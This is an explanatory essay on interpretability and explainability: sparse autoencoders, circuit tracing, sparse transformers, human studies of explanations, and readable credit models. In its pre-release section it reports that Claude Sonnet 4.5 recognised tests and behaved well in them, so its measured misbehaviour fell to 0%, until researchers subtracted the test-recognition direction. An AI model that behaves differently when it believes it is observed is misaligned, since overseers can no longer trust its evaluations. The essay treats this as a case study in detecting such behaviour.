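| Fact about the applicant | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 1 | 0 |
| Is self-employed | −0.5 | 0.87 |
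| Moved house recently | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first number has no single meaning, because all three facts change it. A value of −0.5 could come from self-employment or from a recent move. The two numbers together still identify any fact that is true on its own. But if all three are true of the same person, the patterns cancel and both numbers are zero, just as if none were true. The scheme works only when few of the facts occur together. Concepts in language mostly meet this condition, since any given sentence involves only a small fraction of them, so a language model can represent a great many this way.

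### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the activations of a layer, meaning the numbers that its units produce, and rewrites them as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a long list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, classes this as overcomplete dictionary learning, because the list has more entries than there are activations to describe. A common version works like this:

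f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here x might be 1,000 activations and f the strengths of 20,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. The autoencoder's reconstruction of x from those features is x̂. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ balances the two. Engineers usually also fix the length of each feature's pattern in W₂, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂, without using fewer features. In the example with two numbers, a successful autoencoder would find three features, one for each row of the table.

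Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. A person or another language model names each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hesitation and one for kinds of music that express discontent. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%. Researchers can also strengthen a feature to see what it does. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

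That experiment shows that one feature had a real effect, but it's harder to tell whether a whole list of features is correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Judging these designs by reconstruction alone would therefore overstate how well they recover the true features.

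Sparse autoencoders have also performed worse than a much simpler tool, the linear probe. A probe is a weighted sum of activations that engineers fit to labelled examples to detect one concept. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders did worse than probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detectors had not been trained on. The probes also needed little compute, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods also matched autoencoders at spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations.

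But a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. If so, autoencoders would suit the problem that most worried the pneumonia researchers in the 1990s, a dangerous pattern that nobody suspected.

### Tracing an answer from input to output

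Features are like a list of parts, and circuit tracing tries to show how the parts work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's small commercial model:

1. They trained a replacement model, with 30 million features in place of the original's units.
2. They ran a prompt through it and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original.
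3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected other features and the answer.
4. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They changed those features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

The model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed two steps that a memorised answer would not need. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

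Tests on the original model supported this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

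The last result would be hard to explain if the model did not use Texas as an intermediate step. But the diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps. Working out the state and then the capital is therefore only part of the explanation, even for a question this simple.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The diagrams also treat attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, as fixed, so they do not show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

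At the same success rate, a lender that refused 1,000 people could explain about 250 of the refusals, though the rate might be higher or lower for a credit model. In a successful case, Lindsey and colleagues needed one or two hours to get the overall picture, and longer to test it.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also train networks to be less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. They trained the models on Python code, then deleted as much of each model as they could while keeping its ability to do one simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall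 accuracy.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early layer has one unit that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

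Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes in the circuit, in the complete model, and in ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the network exposed a fault that its developers could then confirm, much as reading a rule exposed the asthma problem.

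Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple. For a model of a given size, more zero weights made the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team does not expect them ever to match the best ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a later model with only five layers, trained on short children's stories.

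A small, readable circuit may also misdescribe the model it came from. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits. It then applied the deletion method to a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The deletion method had apparently built the circuit from parts that the model used for other things.

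The replication also used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", always with one man and one woman. A circuit can get these right by picking the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, without using the first. Many of the circuits seem to have done this, because they failed almost completely when both names were of the same sex. The full model still gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have been doing something else. These results count against the deletion method more than against sparse training, and the replication removed units more crudely than Gao and colleagues did. They are still a reason not to accept an explanation just because it is short and gives the right answers.

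*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether single weights have a consistent meaning across all of the training data, since a part that does one job on a chosen task may do a different job on other data.

### Use before a release

Anthropic used a simpler technique when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the usual tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The measured rate rose to about 8%, according to *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The true rate may have been higher, because the correction was only partial, or lower, if the subtraction disturbed the model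 in other ways. Anthropic still learned before release that it could not rely on the 0%.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained one language model to describe a list of activations in a paragraph and another to turn the paragraph back into activations. The closer the reconstructed activations are to the originals, the more information the paragraph must have preserved. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

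Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the model replied, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

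Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, such as naming a historical source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more often true. A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no comparable way to check claims about what the model was computing, so those are less trustworthy. With a tool like this, the lender could tell when a description misstated the applicant's income, but not when it gave the wrong reason for her refusal.

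Such tools have had mixed results as aids to automated auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, cites another study in which a similar tool gave agents no clear advantage. The survey lists six practical uses for this kind of research, including auditing models and monitoring them for signs of lying. All six concern the safety of general AI systems rather than regulated products such as medical devices or credit models.

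### How much understanding is enough?

Amodei is among the most optimistic about reading whole models. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years researchers would have the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, likely to reveal a wide range of faults. He considered it unacceptable for humanity not to understand how such powerful systems work, and feared that AI would advance faster than interpretability.

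With 2027 a few weeks away, the methods detect some problems, but reliably detecting most of them still looks far off. Lindsey and colleagues, at Amodei's company, warned in 2025 that their method was very likely to miss important computations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a more convenient tool, but people can't trust the individual claims it produces.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team's essay from late 2025, says that near-complete understanding still feels far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how well they reconstructed activations with few features, but felt that these scores had taught it little about whether the tools were useful. It now prefers "proxy tasks", which have a measurable result and stand in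 for a larger goal. One example is finding out how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it does not recognise a test, where, according to the essay, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Other researchers still want the complete account because, as Barez and colleagues describe their position, partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault and so cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. They would start with loose measures of success and tighten them as the methods improve. A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that choosing projects for their foreseeable usefulness steers people away from the most important discoveries, citing Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance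 what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest, practical steps.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the understanding is for. The engineers who traced the Russian replies needed only one correct lead, however much else they had missed. Someone who must promise that a model contains no dangerous mechanism needs to know about the parts nobody has read. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release AI services without fully understanding them if they meet well-defined practical standards, except in high-stakes uses.

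### Why the gap persists

Researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare an explanation with. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that learned operations from group theory, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. In 2023, one team published an explanation of how the networks did this. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Experts who studied these networks closely still gave incomplete explanations, even though the networks were tiny and did exact mathematics. The lender's network is also small by modern standards, but that does not guarantee that an explanation of it would be correct.

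Replacement models add another doubt, since two networks can give the same output by different methods. A replacement may therefore contain features or circuits that do not exist in the original, and miss others that do. Changing features in the original, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, is a good way to test a mechanism that researchers have found, but it does not help much with mechanisms they have missed.

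The computation required is the main obstacle with the largest models. According to Barez and colleagues, training the kind of replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, and is not yet feasible for far larger models. AI can do more of the labour. In one common method, a language model guesses what a feature means from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the guess to predict which new texts will activate it. If the predictions are poor, the guess is probably wrong. But one model labelling millions of features can repeat the same mistake across all of them, and people can check only a sample.

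Many of the tools also depend on the details of transformers. The lender's network has plain layers and no attention, so its engineers would have to adapt the methods. Naming the features would also be harder. A researcher can read the texts that activate a feature and notice that they all mention Texas, but applicants described by 200 facts each may have nothing obvious in common.

### Would this satisfy a court or a certifier?

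Amodei wrote that opacity is a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explanations. The barrier is partial, since Nubank already uses a transformer in credit decisions and American lenders can give reasons without explaining how a model works. He also argued against a law making companies do interpretability analysis, because it was not yet clear what the law should require.

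The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an account of the procedure and principles that a company "actually applied". A successful trace could come closer to providing this than a Shapley share does. Suppose the lender found that features for recent missed payments and high debt produced most of the applicant's 11%, and that suppressing them in the original network lowered the estimate to 5%. The lender could explain this in two sentences, and a court's expert could repeat the test. But the lender might get such a result for only some applicants, though all of them have the same legal right to an account. It would also have to admit how much of the calculation the trace left out, which the applicant could not judge herself.

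A certifier would have more trouble, because certifiers need assurance about what a system will not do. EASA already suggests that evidence could include studies of what parts of a network respond to. A manufacturer might show how its network recognises a runway, but it could not show that no other pathway would ever lead the network to mistake a taxiway for one. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no problem, this should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. Barez and colleagues want every report to state how much of the model it covered, and do not think the analysis should count as sufficient evidence by itself. On their advice, a lender would write "we found no use of sex among the strongest tenth of the connections" rather than "the network does not use sex".

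Researchers can get stronger evidence that a network uses a piece of information than that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor suspects, because of an approval gap between men and women, that a lender's network works out applicants' sex from other facts. She could train a probe on the activations of applicants whose sex she knows. If the probe can distinguish men from women, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, she could remove the pattern the probe relies on and rerun the applications. If the approval gap shrank, and removing random patterns of the same size didn't shrink it, a court would have good evidence of what caused the gap. If nothing changed, the lender could not claim that the test had cleared the network, because the network might also encode sex in a pattern the probe missed.

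## Do explanations help people make or contest decisions?

The only way to find out whether explanations are useful is to watch people use them. A perfectly faithful explanation of the lender's network might not help a loan officer notice a bad estimate or an applicant overturn a refusal, while an unfaithful one might persuade them both.

Researchers seldom test explanation methods with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported one. The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a user test without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences,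 which found that researchers had tested their methods on users in one in five. Some of the 128 tests were weak. Many asked little more than whether people found the method explainable, and 13 papers did not report how many people took part.

### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most of them had help from a model. Its estimates were the same for everyone, but only some people could see its formula. The simplest version had two inputs, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom.

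People who saw this short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. They did not follow those estimates any more closely, though doing so would have made their own more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment because their pricing model badly overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same effect appeared in the second experiment, which used lower prices. It did not appear in the third, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

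The researchers had picked that apartment because they could read the formula and see that it would overvalue bathrooms. As with the asthma rule, a readable model helped the people who were looking for its faults, but it didn't help the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another. A loan officer with a pile of applications is in the same position as the participants, though an experienced officer might notice more than these online workers did.

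### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

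| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heat maps raised it by about two. That increase could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

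In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, and the heat map plainly marked areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still agreed with the model. The map apparently showed accurately what the model had used, so it did not fail to help because it was unfaithful.

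Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) lists among the few in its field with a low risk of bias. The surgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

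### The average effect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

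Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while people using the AI reached 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. If the lender's officers are worse than its network at predicting default, their review may make the predictions less accurate, with or without an explanation.

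The results varied greatly between experiments, so some explanations may help and others may do harm even if the average effect is near zero.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations can reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

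The drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in large mazes, because following a line and looking for a crossed wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but were tedious to check, and people who got them over-relied as much as people with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

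Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In an earlier experiment they describe, researchers tried to make people think harder, for example by having them wait before seeing the AI's explanation. This reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected correct advice more often, and they least liked and trusted the versions that were most effective at reducing over-reliance.

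The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a mistake that anyone could see. A loan officer cannot check an 11% estimate this way, but he can check some of its inputs. If the explanation lists debts of £24,000 as an important factor, he can compare that figure with the applicant's bank statements.

### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct, and may not describe how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affected 308 people answering hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The last column below averages people's accuracy across the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

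| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. They also raised wrong answers' average rating for how well justified they seemed, from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. The experiment's links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources.

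The best choice depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, overall accuracy would be 72% with explanations alone and 69% with links alone. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might then choose explanations, and its staff would be worse at catching the chatbot's rare mistakes.

People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a model that writes more polished explanations could make its mistakes harder to notice.

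*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment with professionals, seems more encouraging. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases. Some worked alone and others had help from GPT-4, by then an old model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

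Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it had to write out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time whether they saw the full reasoning or the short answer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reasoning helped them catch errors.

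A third format, which resembles the way doctors normally work, listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. This format made over-reliance much worse. Radiologists accepted GPT-4's first suggestion at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

### Warnings about bias

An explanation could also warn people that a model is biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on the COMPAS data. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated.

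Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The gap between a person's accuracy for black and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher, averaged 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the charts. Daish and colleagues credit the charts with making decisions fairer.

However, each person made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and luck produces bigger gaps over fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time about both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers made no significant difference. But the gaps they observed are so close to what luck would produce that the charts may have had no effect.

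### Evidence for an appeal

The people in these experiments were deciding whether to accept a model's advice, but a refused loan applicant is responding to a decision already made. If she learns that £4,000 less debt would have got her the loan, she can pay off that much and apply again. Freiesleben and colleagues call this recourse, and distinguish it from contesting the decision, which means arguing that the lender judged her wrongly or unfairly the first time.

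*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* says that a mistake may come from outside the model's logic. If a lender has recorded an applicant's debts wrongly, a faithful explanation would attribute the refusal to high debts, but she would still need to see the recorded figures to find the mistake.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists five obstacles to successfully challenging a decision: a person may have no reasons for the decision, no evidence with which to test those reasons, nowhere to appeal, no clear standard to argue from, or no effective remedy if she wins. It argues that research and regulation concentrate on the first and neglect the others. The Houston teachers lacked evidence, since they could not check their scores without other teachers' data. CK, the Austrian phone customer, lacked an effective remedy and received nothing despite winning a final judgment.

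*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people considered a procedure fairer if they could contest the result, while human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness. But a lender could make its procedure seem fair by offering an appeal that almost never succeeds.

### What a requirement should specify

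A rule meant to correct errors should specify who is supposed to catch them and what kinds of error they should catch. It should then require testing those people on cases that contain such errors. The lender could plant a fault, such as a debt entered twice, in 20 of 100 old applications. One group of loan officers would see only the network's estimates, and another would also see the explanations.

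Suppose the explanations helped officers catch 12 faults instead of 6, but also led them to reject 20 of the 80 sound estimates instead of 4. The rule should require the lender to report both results, because six more corrections may not be worth 16 more mistakes. Officers' satisfaction should not count as evidence, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave high ratings to explanations of wrong answers. The rule should also let the lender replace explanations with something that works better, such as a warning about unusual applications or a requirement that officers record their own view first.

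A rule meant to help people contest decisions should cover the whole appeal. A loan applicant needs the data the lender used, a reason for the decision that someone has checked by rerunning the network, and a statement of what would count as a wrong decision. She also needs a reviewer with the authority to approve the loan and a deadline for the answer. A regulator could test the procedure by sending in people with invented applications, planting mistakes that cause refusals in some of their files, and counting how many of those refusals they overturn.

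## Can models that are readable by design replace deep networks?

A lender could avoid much of the trouble of explaining a deep network by using a model that people can read. The reason for refusing an applicant would then be a step in the model's calculation. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2018 that high-stakes decisions should start from such models. Her case is strong for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files and criminal records, although newer opaque models have weakened it. The case is much weaker for images, text and sensor readings.

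### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's argument starts from her claim that a simpler model used to explain a network must be wrong about some cases. If such a model agreed with the lender's network on 90% of applicants, one applicant in ten would get an explanation that does not fit their case, and no applicant could tell whether theirs did. The lender would also have to check two models for faults instead of one.

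Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS, the score that a judge cited when sentencing Eric Loomis, needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff entered 1% of those facts wrongly, about 73% of defendants would have at least one mistake in their files, compared with 3% for a model that needed only three facts. Rudin adds that COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know they have to allow for this themselves.

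Being readable would not excuse a model that made many more mistakes, but Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always reduces accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data, and its most accurate models were simple. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted defaults just as well, and one that she helped to build won a prize.

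### Why a simple model might exist

She explains such results with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model f whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's:

error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

If two models differ by only a few mistakes on a lender's old loans, the lender cannot tell from those loans which model is better, so many different models may be acceptable. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. She suspects that such sets are common, because very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data.

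Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that she has not proved that the sets are usually large or that large sets contain simple models. Even if a simple model exists, a lender might not find it, because finding the best decision tree can take an enormous amount of computation. The Rashomon argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but the lender has to build one to know how accurate it is.

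If a simple model does well on old loans, there is a mathematical reason to expect it to do about as well on new ones. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give this bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ for all of M candidate models at once:

error on new cases ≤ error on the n training cases + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose the lender chooses among a million possible points scores using 10,000 old loans. With 95% probability, the chosen score's error rate on new applicants will be at most 2.9 percentage points higher than on the old loans, if the new applicants resemble the old ones. For a network with three million weights, the number of possible models, M, is so large that the bound is useless. The network may still do well, since Crook and colleagues note that networks often predict new cases well even when they have more weights than training examples.

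### A rule list for predicting arrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from Broward County, Florida, to build a model that predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years. This is the whole model:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
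3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest total that any completed version could reach. If a list it has already found has a lower total than that, it discards the unfinished list and every list that starts with the same rules. It can therefore prove that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

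On test data, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues also matched the accuracy of random forests, which are much harder to read. The list and COMPAS had similar racial gaps in their error rates, so making the model readable did not make it fair. But anyone can see that the list treats a 19-year-old man with no record differently from a woman of the same age, whereas Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used his gender.

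### A points score for the lender

Rule lists give only a yes or no, while a points score also gives an estimate of risk. A program can choose the points by a method similar to CORELS, for example by trying whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalising each extra item. Suppose the lender did this and got the following score:

| Fact | Points | The refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | +2 | +2 (eight months ago) |
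| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +2 | +2 (£24,000 on an income of £50,000) |
| Less than two years in current job | +1 | +1 |
| Three or more credit applications in six months | +1 | 0 |
| Customer of the lender for at least five years | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | 4 |

A formula converts the total into a chance of default:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4.1 − 0.5 × points))

Two points mean a risk of 4%, three mean 7% and four mean 11%. With a limit of 8%, the lender refuses anyone with four points or more.

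The applicant can check every line, and she can see more than one way to get the loan. Her total falls to two if she pays off £4,000, which brings her debts down to 40% of her income, or if she waits until the missed payment is more than a year old. Rudin criticises counterfactual explanations of black boxes partly because the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant, but an applicant who can see the whole score can decide that herself.

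One weakness of the score is that the estimated risk can jump at its thresholds. Someone in her position who owed £20,000 would have an estimated risk of 4%, and one more pound of debt would raise it to 11%.

### Reading an additive model

A generalised additive model, the form behind Caruana's pneumonia models, avoids these jumps by replacing each item's points with a curve:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

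Here p is the chance of default and each f is the curve for one fact about the applicant.

To read a curve, the applicant finds her own value along the bottom and looks at the curve's height there. That height is the amount this fact adds to her total. Suppose the curve for debt is at −0.2 for £10,000 and 0.5 for £24,000. The difference is 0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2, so if she owes £24,000, the model gives her about twice the odds of default of an otherwise identical person who owes £10,000. Where the curve is flat, a change in debt makes no difference. A sudden jump, like those in the pneumonia model's age curve, is a reason to investigate.

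Still, 200 curves would be a lot to read, so the lender would probably have to cut its 200 facts to a few dozen.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Opaque models for tabular data have improved since 2018. Boosted trees were the standard choice for years. They add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Tabular foundation models now beat them on many benchmarks. A developer trains such a model in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender can then give it a table of old loans along with a new application and get an estimate without training its own model. One of the best, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters.

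*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a rival model, ranks 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. The additive model in this ranking is the explainable boosting machine, which was developed from the pneumonia models. The last column below shows the average share of a method's error that a user could eliminate by switching to the best method for each table.

| Model | Can a person read it? | Elo rating | Room for improvement |
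|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes, if it has few inputs | 949 | 34.6% |
| Random forest | No | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Additive model | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | No | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | No | 1,859 | 7.6% |

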